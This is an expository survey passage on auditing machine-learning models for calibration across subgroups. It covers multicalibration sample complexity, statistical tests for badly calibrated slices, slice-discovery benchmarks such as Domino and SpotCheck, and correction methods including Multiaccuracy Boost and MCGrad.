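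Until 2026 nobody knew how many labels multicalibration requires. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a predictor with multicalibration error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labels, whereas ordinary calibration takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Multicalibration error here is the largest value, across groups, of the ECE within a group multiplied by the group's prevalence. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, multicalibration takes a million labels and ordinary calibration takes 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

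A predictor that always gives the overall average is calibrated, so ordinary calibration requires only enough labels to estimate that average. The lower bound for multicalibration comes from a problem whose groups rule out such a constant predictor.

The inputs in that problem are about $m = 1/\varepsilon$ equally likely points in a row. The true probability rises along the row like a staircase, and hidden bits alter the steps by about $1/m$. The proof uses groups that can be combined to approximate any division of the row into a left part and a right part. Because the staircase only rises, among points that receive the same prediction, those where it is too high all lie on one side of those where it is too low. The groups can therefore separate the two kinds of error before they cancel, so a multicalibrated predictor has to be close enough to the true probability at most points to reveal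 the hidden bits. Detecting a difference of $1/m$ at one point takes about $m^2$ labels there, so all $m$ points take about $m^3$, or $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

The result applies when the number of groups can grow as some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$, though the hard problem needs far fewer groups. It does not apply when the number of groups stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In that case, $k$ groups divide the inputs into at most $2^k$ cells, according to which groups each input belongs to, and the learner can estimate the average in each cell. This takes about $2^k\varepsilon^{-2}$ labels, with the same exponent on $\varepsilon$ as ordinary calibration, but the factor $2^k$ is about a million for 20 groups.

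Adding groups otherwise requires few extra labels, because their number enters the upper bound only through its logarithm. A rare slice requires many labels because it needs high precision. A 10-point gap on a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.00001 to the error, so $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than that, and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is then at least $10^{15}$. This is the worst case for learning a new predictor. Checking an existing model's average confidence on a known slice takes only the 1.1 million random labels in the table.

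The exponent rises if a model must predict more than a probability. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that $k$ linked quantities require about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ labels when $k$ is at least 2. One of their examples is a hospital model that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of patients' length of stay. For those three quantities, it would need on the order of ten billion labels at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

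### Measuring the distance to multicalibration

A natural measure of how badly a model fails is the smallest average change to its predictions that would make it perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that no finite number of labels is enough to estimate this measure in general.

Their counterexample has three equally common inputs, A, B and C, and two groups, {A, B} and {B, C}. The model predicts 0.5 for everything. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, both groups average 0.5, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero. If the true probability for C is 0.8001 instead, the second group's average is slightly above 0.5, and the only predictor calibrated on both groups is the true one, more than 0.3 away. An auditor would need the exact probability for C to tell the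 two cases apart.

Derhake and colleagues remove the jump by smoothing the distance over small changes in the true probabilities. They prove that smoothing the distance is equivalent to also requiring calibration on every overlap between groups. In the example, the overlap is B, where the model predicts 0.5 but the true probability is 0.2, so the distance is about 0.3 in both cases.

An auditor can estimate the smoothed distance if the groups form only a few cells and none is too rare. In the paper's bound, the number of labels grows in proportion to one over the prevalence of the rarest cell. It can also grow exponentially with the number of groups. The paper's example has one cell for each combination of yes-or-no attributes, and the model predicts 50% everywhere. Either every outcome is a coin flip or the outcome is fixed within each cell, and an auditor can't tell which without at least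 two labels from the same cell. With 30 attributes, the auditor would need about 39,000 labels before two were likely to come from the same cell.

A simpler measure is the calibration error of the worst group, with each group's error weighted by the group's prevalence. Without the weights, a group that almost never appears could determine the result, even though no auditor could detect it with a reasonable number of labels. Like the tolerance in multiaccuracy, the weights leave rare slices largely unprotected.

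### The worst of many slices looks bad by chance

The label counts in the table apply to a slice chosen in advance, but an auditor searches many slices and reports the worst. Suppose it searches 1,000 separate slices with ten labels each, and the model is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence on all of them. The chance of four or fewer right answers on any one slice is 0.64%, so about six slices will look at least as bad as the paediatric questions by chance.

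A stricter threshold would prevent these false alarms but would also miss most real failures. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among 1,000 slices would flag a slice only if the model got at most one of its ten answers right. The model has less than a 5% chance of doing that badly on a slice where its true accuracy is 40%.

It is better to search on one part of the data and confirm the few worst slices on another. On ten fresh labels, a calibrated slice that looked bad by chance will average eight right answers, whereas a slice with a true accuracy of 40% will still average four. Confirmation can also take far fewer labels than discovery, because once the auditor has defined the slice, it can pick matching inputs from unlabelled data and request labels only for those. Confirming a 10-point gap then takes about 110 labels instead of 1.1 million, although someone still has to collect the 1.1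 million inputs.

Modenesi and colleagues form pockets on one sample and test them on another, using confidence intervals adjusted for the number of pockets. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate was near or below 5%, except when records from the same source, such as one hospital, were strongly correlated. When a test finds no significant error in a pocket, the interval still shows how large an average error the data can rule out there.

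Medical researchers face the same problem when they search for subgroups of patients who benefit from a treatment. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) warns that such searches tend to find spurious subgroups even when the treatment works equally well for everyone. To address this, it runs the full search on simulated data without subgroup differences and sets the threshold from the results.

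### A test for whether a bad slice exists

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, combine fresh data with a simulated threshold. They ask only whether some badly calibrated slice exists, because methods that identify or correct slices typically need at least tens of thousands of records for a statistical guarantee. To look for overconfidence, their test works as follows:

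1. Split the labelled data in two. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual.
2. Sort the second part by predicted residual, with the most overconfident predictions first.
3. Go down the list and keep a running total of confidence minus outcome, after subtracting a tolerance from the confidence. Weight each term by the size of its predicted residual.
4. Record the highest point that the total reaches with any of the residual models, and compare it with a threshold.

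If the residual models have found a bad slice, the total climbs through that slice and then levels off or falls at what statisticians call a change point. Suppose the second part has 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, the tolerance is 5 points, and the sorting puts a slice of 100 answers with 40% accuracy at the top. Without the weights, the total climbs by an average of 0.35 per answer to 35. If the other answers are calibrated, it then falls by an average of 0.05 per answer and ends at −10. The peak reveals the slice, which an average over all 1,000 answers would miss.

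To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues replace the real outcomes with random ones, drawn as if the model's error were exactly at the tolerance on every input. They repeat this many times, recompute the peak each time, and take the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed, which is about 27 in the unweighted example. Each simulation takes the highest peak over all the residual models and cut-offs, so the threshold allows for the selection effect. With a single split, the limit on false alarms holds for any sample size. A more powerful version uses cross-validation, so that each record is used for both fitting and testing. That version is proven to keep to the limit only for large samples, but in simulations it did so with as few as 100 records.

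A slice of 10 answers would raise the unweighted total to only 3.5, far below the threshold. The weights help by reducing noise from answers with small predicted residuals, but only after the residual models have been trained on enough of the slice to learn it.

The test detected miscalibration more often than the alternatives in every simulated setting, and in some twice as often as a test that sorts the data into bins. It also did best on two models trained on real data. With 2,000 to 8,000 audit records, it found that a hospital's readmission model overestimated the risk for some patients. With 2,000 to 6,000, it found that a toxic-comment classifier underestimated toxicity.

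In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) audited a model that predicts death within a year. They drew audit sets of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and repeated the test 40 times. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods.

None of this is evidence about rare slices. The badly calibrated inputs in the 2024 simulations made up 30% to 80% of the data. Nobody knew the true size of the slices in the real data, but a sample of 8,000 contains on average less than one example of a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses the test for skin-cancer models and describes it as a check on all subgroups that appear in the audit dataset. A rare slice may not appear in that dataset, or may appear too seldom to affect the result.

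A positive result also does not establish which inputs belong to the slice. The running total can pass the threshold when a residual model has found only some of the bad inputs and has included some good ones. Feng and colleagues note that the position of the peak suggests the size of the slice, and that shuffling one variable at a time shows which variables the detection depends on. For the mortality model, the important variables were age and predicted risk. Plots by age then showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. These plots were made after the search, so the exact boundaries would need confirmation on new patients.

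The choice of residual model also matters. Random forests were poor at auditing another random forest, which had already extracted most of the patterns they could find, and a different kind of model did better. Trying several kinds reduces the test's power only slightly, because in Feng and colleagues' analysis the number of residual models affects power only through its logarithm.

### Choosing each label as the audit proceeds

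In an expensive audit, people often look at each result before deciding what to label next and when to stop, which makes ordinary significance tests invalid. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces these tests with a series of bets against the hypothesis that accuracy meets a target on every slice above a chosen prevalence.

Suppose the target accuracy is 80% and every answer has at least 80% confidence, so any slice with accuracy below 80% is overconfident. The auditor picks a slice, draws an input from it and bets that the accuracy there is only 40%. A wrong answer triples the auditor's money and a right answer halves it. If the true accuracy is 80%, the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and if it is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if every slice is at least 80% accurate, the chance of ever turning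 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor switches between slices and whenever it stops. If the true accuracy is 40%, reaching 20 typically takes about eight labels.

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 labels. They needed so few because they drew inputs directly from a suspected slice. The auditor therefore needs a good guess about which slice to test and a supply of inputs from it. The test can also succeed without identifying the worst slice.

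An audit that finds nothing is evidence about the model only to the extent that the search would have found a bad slice. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed to eventually find a bad slice whenever one exists, passing the audit with a large enough budget certifies the model. The simplest strategy they give with this guarantee is to label random inputs and fit a model to the results. For a slice that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, this again yields about one example per 10,000 labels.

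## Slice discovery tested on planted failures

Slice discovery automatically finds coherent slices of evaluation data on which a model does badly. A slice is coherent if a person could say what its members share, as in "X-rays without a chest drain". On real data nobody has a complete list of a model's bad slices, so researchers can check the slices a method reports but can't count the ones it misses. To count misses, they plant failures by building a model that does badly on slices they have chosen.

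*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains why simpler scores mislead. A method could return a random handful of misclassified images, which have a 100% error rate and nothing in common. Or suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such images.

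### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a slice discovery method and a benchmark of planted failures that later researchers still use. The method, also called Domino, needs the model's predictions and the true labels but not access to the model's internals.

1. **Embed.** Convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. For photographs Domino uses CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to place images and text in the same space.
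2. **Slice.** Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in a cluster, subtract the average for the cluster's most common class, and return the phrase whose text embedding matches the result best. The candidates for everyday photographs come from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

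The second step chooses clusters $S_j$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. An ordinary clustering method would use only the embedding. The extra terms favour clusters with one type of error, for example X-rays that show a collapsed lung but that the model calls healthy. A larger $\gamma$ gives errors more weight relative to similarity, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. They fit 25 clusters and keep those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

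### How much Domino recovered

The benchmark has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one planted slice. Most use photographs, and the rest use chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity.

| Kind of slice | How the failure arises | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlation | The label usually occurs with another attribute, and the model fails where it doesn't | 706 |
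| Noisy label | Between 1% and 30% of a subclass has wrong labels | 327 |

The score is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical inputs that belong to the planted slice. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

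Precision-at-10 is a lenient score. A method that finds ten images from a slice of 500 gets a perfect score, even if the other 490 are scattered across other clusters. The scorer also picks whichever discovered slice best matches the planted one, which a user who doesn't know the planted slice can't do. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to individual objects within images, justifies the focus on precision by noting that a method may split a planted slice or merge two, so any measure of recall depends on the rule for matching discovered slices to planted ones.

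On correlation slices in photographs, the much simpler method of sorting inputs by true label and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model. For example, if a classifier has learned to associate birds with sky, its false positives already include many of the photos of sky without birds.

### Later methods

Domino's results are now more than four years old, and newer methods recover more. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for errors and coherence together. They link each input to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then give each input a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

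$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,q_{ij}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards choosing inputs with large losses, and the second rewards choosing neighbours. A cap on the total weight fixes the size of the slice in advance, at 5% of the data for small datasets and 1% for large ones.

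Yu and colleagues ran four methods on the 886 publicly available settings. Spotlight searches the embedding space for one dense region of high loss, and PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, clusters a two-dimensional map of the data. The table shows average precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
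| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. The model did better than its overall average on several of the planted slices, so those slices had no failure to find. They therefore scored only the worst slice in each setting.

The newest method scores higher, but on an easier task. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "dark skin" and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It clusters the misclassified inputs by their predicted concepts. On four image datasets with two known slices each, its precision-at-10 was between 0.78 and 1.0, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. The method requires concept labels that can describe the failure. It also penalizes very small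 slices when ranking them for a user to inspect, because some small clusters are only noise.

Slice discovery also works on text if a language model supplies the embeddings. Yu and colleagues applied their method to a classifier of toxic online comments, which caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice the method found. The researchers showed ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole toxic class, asked for the main difference, and then read the comments themselves. Most of the slice spoke positively of minority groups, which the classifier apparently associated with harmless comments. Nobody had planted this slice, so the experiment can't show what the method missed.

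*CASPER* (2026) is about regression testing, or checking whether an update has broken something, for systems built on language models. It describes another mixture-model method, EDisa. But the planted benchmarks in this section contain images, brain recordings or tables, not free text.

### Synthetic images with known blind spots

A model trained on photographs can have bad slices that nobody planted. A method that finds one gets no credit, and the scorer can't distinguish the finding from a false alarm. Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem with SpotCheck, which generates simple images of coloured shapes. The model is trained to detect whether an image contains a square. They plant a blind spot, such as "orange striped squares with text on a grey background", by mislabelling every training image that fits the description. The resulting models classified about 99% of other images correctly,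 but almost none of those in the blind spot.

Their score is stricter than precision-at-10. A discovered slice counts only if at least 80% of its images come from one blind spot, and a blind spot counts as found only if those slices together cover at least 80% of it. They repeated the experiment on photographs from two public collections, COCO and OpenImages, with looser thresholds because the task is harder. The table shows the average share of planted blind spots that each method found.

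| Method | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow (a decision tree) | 43% | 9% | 39% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 56% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 57% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 61% |

On synthetic images, between 2% and 9% of the reported slices were false alarms. Plumb and colleagues warn against using the synthetic rates as estimates for realistic data, and the results in the COCO column support that warning.

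PlaneSpot has the highest rate in every column here but scored lowest in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Each team's method came first in that team's tests. The ranking therefore seems to depend heavily on the benchmark, so the latest winner may not do best on a new dataset.

Tuning adds to this uncertainty because an auditor of a real model has no known blind spots to tune on. Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings on 20 models whose blind spots they knew. On those models, PlaneSpot found 95% of blind spots with the best weight on the classifier's confidence and 57% with a weight of zero.

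### Slice size, number of slices and embedding

Smaller slices are usually harder to find. In SpotCheck, each feature added to a blind spot's definition roughly halves the share of images it covers. A blind spot defined by five features covers about 3% of images, and one defined by seven covers about 0.8%. Every method except Spotlight found fewer blind spots as the number of features rose. On COCO, all four methods did worse on blind spots defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than on those defined by one, such as zebras.

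Eyuboglu and colleagues also report generally lower scores on rare slices than on the other two kinds. In Yu and colleagues' rerun, however, Domino did slightly better on rare slices than on the others. This may be because they chose the worst slice in each setting, which removes slices where the model barely failed.

The lowest prevalence in Domino's benchmark is 1% of a class. The COCO experiments allowed rarer blind spots, with a minimum of 100 training images for a two-object blind spot, or 0.15% of the full training set. Even that is 15 times as common as 1 in 10,000. The methods' settings also make very small slices harder to find. If the manifold-compactness method must return 1% of 16,800 images, a slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would supply only one or two of the 168 returned.

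As the number of blind spots in a model rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them, and false alarms became more common. The methods often merged two blind spots into one cluster. Plumb and colleagues examined ten cases where PlaneSpot had done this. In eight, they could see the blind spots as separate groups on PlaneSpot's map, so the error came from the clustering, not the embedding. The researchers also point out that earlier benchmarks mostly planted one failure per model, which makes a method look better than it would on a model with many.

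The best embedding depends on the data:

- On photographs, CLIP and an image-only network did equally well with trained classifiers. Both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 percentage points of precision-at-10.
- On correlation slices that advantage was much smaller. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them internally.
- On SpotCheck's coloured shapes, replacing CLIP with the classifier's own representation raised Domino's discovery rate from 64% to 80%.

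CLIP was trained on web images, which look more like COCO photographs than like striped squares. An auditor for an unusual kind of input may need an embedding trained for that kind of input. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and it scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for the best image-only alternative.

### Why an error slice is not a confidence failure

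All of these benchmarks plant slices with many errors, but a slice with misplaced confidence can have few errors. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions about drug interactions at 60% confidence and 1,000 about doses at 99%.

| | Interactions | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Errors | 400 | 100 |
| Errors that the confidence implies | 400 | 10 |
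| Average residual | 0 | −0.09 |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The model is calibrated on interactions, but on doses it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies. A method that looks for errors would still report the interactions first. So would Spotlight or the manifold-compactness method, which look for high loss, because uncertain answers have high loss even when the uncertainty is justified. CB-SLICE discards every correct answer before clustering, so its clusters alone can't show whether confidence in a slice is too high.

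Domino could rank either slice first, because it keeps the clusters where predictions and labels differ most, and that difference depends on the form of the predictions. If they are entered as yes-or-no answers, predictions and labels differ more on the interactions. If they are entered as probabilities, the difference is the size of the average residual, which puts the doses first. The benchmark doesn't test this, because its planted slices were chosen for low accuracy.

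### Searching on the residual

An auditor trained to predict a model's errors learns which questions are hard. If it instead predicts the residual, the difference between the model's correctness and its confidence, it flags a hard question only when the confidence doesn't reflect the difficulty.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, built a search of this kind for tabular data, called Bias Scan. It asks how much better the outcomes in a slice fit if the odds of every prediction there are multiplied by some number $q$. With $f_i$ as the confidence and $y_i$ as the outcome, the score of a slice $S$ is

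$$\max_q \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\,y_i \log q - \log(1 - f_i + q f_i)\,\bigr]$$

A best $q$ below 1 means overconfidence. For 100 interaction questions with 60 right answers, the best $q$ is 1 and the score is zero. For 100 dose questions with 90 right answers, the best $q$ is 1/11 and the score is 14.4, so the corrected odds make the outcomes almost two million times as likely. A slice at 80% confidence and 70% accuracy scores only 2.8 on 100 answers. Gaps of similar size are much easier to detect when confidence is close to 100%.

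To find the best slice, the scan takes one attribute at a time, holds the others fixed, and picks the set of values that gives the highest score. Because of a mathematical property of the score, an attribute with $k$ values requires about $k$ checks instead of $2^k$. The scan cycles through the attributes until the score stops rising. Like Feng and colleagues, Zhang and Neill use simulated outcomes to account for the number of slices searched.

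The scan was tested on planted miscalibration. In tables with four attributes of six values each, the odds for 100 records were multiplied by about 4.5, which turns a probability of 50% into 82%. When the error was spread over eight related combinations of three attributes, the scan recovered about 75% of the affected records, and 80% of the records it reported were affected. A lasso regression on the residuals, which considers each combination separately, recovered 35% of the affected records, and 45% of the records it reported were affected. The lasso detected the error more often when it was confined to a single combination. A single combination of three attributes has a prevalence of 1 in 216, or about 0.5%, which is lower than in Domino's benchmark but much higher than 1 in 10,000.

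Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, extended the scan to compare a protected group with everyone else. They took the attributes of real defendants from data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and generated 100 datasets with artificial outcomes and predictions. They planted miscalibration in a random subgroup in each dataset and measured how much that subgroup overlapped with the one an auditor reported. Their scans beat an auditor from Kearns and colleagues' work. They also beat Multiaccuracy Boost when the error affected a smaller subgroup, and matched it when the error affected the whole protected group.

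In another experiment, Boxer and colleagues directly tested the difference between errors and misplaced confidence. They raised a subgroup's true and predicted risk by the same amount, so the predictions stayed calibrated. The scans that compare predictions among people with the same outcome, as a comparison of false-positive rates does, still flagged the subgroup. The scan that compares outcomes among people with the same predicted probability did not.

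As with the earlier coin flips, overconfidence can cancel out when a search uses the probability of the label. In loan default data, Zhang and Neill found a subgroup whose predicted and observed default rates were both 61%. Its average residual was therefore zero, even though the classifier was overconfident about both the low-risk and high-risk customers in it. They found the subgroup by scanning for groups with more misclassifications than the predictions implied.

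These tests show that a search on the residual can recover planted miscalibration in tables with a few attributes. Apart from the simulated miscalibration fields of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, there is little comparable evidence for images or text. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Multiaccuracy Boost, and it scored less than half as high as Domino's mixture model on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs. But they had planted errors in those slices, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method finds misplaced confidence.

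### From planted failures to natural ones

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Mislabelling every training image in a slice produces a model that is almost always wrong there, whereas a natural failure may affect one answer in ten. Plumb and colleagues tried weaker methods on 50 synthetic models. Mislabelling half of the slice's images planted all the intended failures in 36 of them, but mislabelling 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, although missing data is a common explanation for failures in practice.

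They accept that natural blind spots may differ from planted ones and call this an open question. They defend their approach by pointing out that the trends were the same on photographs as on synthetic images, though discovery rates differed, and that methods that fail in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to work in a harder one. Boxer and colleagues add that a real biased group may not match any neat combination of attributes, and that the size of the error may vary within it. Yu and colleagues object that a benchmark can include only planted slices that its annotations describe, so it misses failures nobody thought to annotate. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security about the slices it misses.

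A planted test can give good evidence that a method is weak. A method that merges two blind spots among coloured squares will probably merge blind spots in medical images too. High recovery of planted failures is weaker evidence that a method will find real ones, especially if the real ones are rarer or milder.

Plumb and colleagues also propose a test that needs no planted failures. One person describes what the members of a reported slice share. Someone else then collects new images that fit the description, without seeing the model's answers, and measures the model's accuracy on them. Plumb and colleagues tried a version of this test on a classifier that earlier researchers thought relied on people's hands to recognise a tench, a freshwater fish. The classifier was right on 40 of 40 new images of people holding a tench and 39 of 40 of a tench in a net, but only 35 of 40 taken underwater.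 This suggests that its weakness is underwater images rather than missing hands, but 40 images per group are barely enough to tell. If the classifier were equally accurate on held and underwater fish, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 35 would occur about 5% of the time.

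## Boosting auditors tested on real data and in production

Researchers can test an auditor without planting failures by hiding which examples belong to known groups and checking whether the auditor still helps those groups. Kim and colleagues did this in 2018 with Multiaccuracy Boost, which repeatedly fits a simple model to another model's errors and adjusts that model's predictions. Their experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and the results are for classification error rather than calibration error. Meta has since deployed a related method on hundreds of models.

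### Faces and incomes without group labels

Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify gender on more than 200,000 face images. They then audited it on LFW+a, another face dataset with similar demographics. The auditor was a ridge regression on a compressed representation of each image. It never received anyone's race, and it learned about gender only through the network's errors, since gender was the label. The table compares the auditor's corrections with retraining the network's last two layers on the audit data, which requires access to the network's internals.

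| Group | Share of images | Original error | After Multiaccuracy Boost | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Other women | 18.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Black men | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other men | 76.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

(The paper swaps the shares of Black men and other women, which the table corrects.)

About 145 of the 6,880 test images were of Black women, so mistakes on them fell from about 30 to about 12. But the error rate for men as a whole rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, which is about 135 more mistakes, while mistakes on women fell by about 170. The paper reports an overall error of 4.1% after the correction, but its group rates imply about 4.9%, down from 5.4%.

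The rise for men doesn't necessarily contradict the do-no-harm theorem, which limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus $4\beta$. Three times 0.7% is 2.1%, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.28 points to account for the remaining 1.1 points. For a group with a prevalence of 79%, that corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.002, and the rise is within the theorem's limit at any looser tolerance. The theorem also applies only if the auditor can test for the group. But the rise does contradict the paper's conclusion that the method "does not harm the populations that are already classified well". It probably happened because the correction moved predictions towards "woman" for every image that resembled the misclassified women, including some images of men.

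The 855-image audit described earlier used PPB, a smaller and more balanced collection. The test set had only 88 images of dark-skinned women, so the drop in their error rate to 12.5% meant 11 mistakes instead of 35. Mistakes on men rose from one to four. Retraining lowered the error rate for dark-skinned women further, to 6.8%, but Multiaccuracy Boost could outperform it when Kim and colleagues used a smaller audit set.

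Kim and colleagues also tested whether the image representation matters. Their main experiments used a representation from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images without any gender labels. When the auditor instead used one of the classifier's own last two layers, the error rate for dark-skinned women on PPB was 13.6% with one layer and 17.0% with the other. They suggest that the autoencoder keeps information such as skin colour, which a gender classifier may discard. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the counts are small, with 11 mistakes for the autoencoder and 12 and 15 for the two layers.

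The auditor's scores can also show people where the model is wrong. In the first round on PPB, the three highest-scored images were all of women, both Black and white. The lowest-scored images were of men in suits, which suggests that the classifier treated a suit as strong evidence that the person was a man. After one correction, the highest-scored images were all of dark-skinned women, a smaller group within the first. A person still had to look at the images to recognise what they shared.

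Kim and colleagues then audited a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, after removing race and gender from the data. The auditor was a small decision tree that used 3,017 audit records. Overall error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, but the improvement varied by group. White men, who made up 63% of the data, had the highest error rate, which fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. The rate for Black women, who made up 5%, was already low and fell from 4.8% to 4.5%, or about two fewer mistakes in a test set of 15,060 people. In another test, on real health records with artificial disease outcomes, the error rate for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%, although the auditor had no data on age or gender.

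The smallest group in any of these experiments was Black women in LFW+a, who made up 2.1% of the images. They were about 200 times as common as a slice that makes up 1 in 10,000 examples.

### When ordinary calibration is enough

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested whether multicalibration algorithms improve on simpler methods. They ran two families of these algorithms more than 45,000 times, on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. One family was the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The benchmark is becoming dated, since its largest model had only 90 million parameters.

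They defined 10 to 20 groups per dataset in advance and measured a smoothed version of the ECE on the worst group. Some of their results:

| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
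| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall, such as neural networks and logistic regression, were mostly well calibrated on the groups too, and multicalibration rarely helped them. It helped badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. Isotonic regression did so in four, and it outperformed multicalibration on the comment classifier.

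The correction also needs data that could have trained the model. For a neural network on mortgage applications, setting aside 40% of the training data for the correction gave the best worst-group calibration, while setting aside 10% gave the best accuracy, about two points higher. On the medical survey, the original algorithm's results are identical for all six kinds of model, presumably because the selected runs gave all the data to the correction and none to the model. The accuracy in those runs is 83.5%, against 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

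Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first because it is fast and has no settings to tune. That is reasonable advice for the groups they studied, but they excluded groups smaller than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms tend to overfit them. Their results therefore don't show that a calibrated model is also calibrated on rare groups.

### How MCGrad works

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Meta uses in production. Users choose features, such as age and country, and the algorithm searches for badly calibrated regions itself. This matters because, in Tax and colleagues' experience, many engineers struggle to say which groups need protection.

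MCGrad uses boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. It works as follows:

1. Give the trees the chosen features and the model's current prediction, and train them to correct that prediction.
2. Add the trees' output to the prediction's log-odds, then multiply the result by a fitted constant, usually close to 1.
3. Repeat with the new predictions until the log loss (cross-entropy) on held-out data stops improving.
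4. Train again on all the data with the best number of rounds.

Because the current prediction is one of the features, a tree can split on both topic and confidence. In the earlier example, a model was overconfident on dose questions at 90% confidence and underconfident on them at 60%, so its average error on doses was zero. A tree can separate out the dose questions, split them at 75% confidence, and lower the confidences above that point while raising those below it. Each leaf covers a slice within a range of confidence, which is the kind of cell that multicalibration requires an auditor to check.

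MCGrad needs more than one round because each correction changes which inputs share a confidence level. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 public datasets. Early stopping is meant to prevent the extra rounds from doing harm. If the first round makes the held-out loss worse, MCGrad returns the original predictions.

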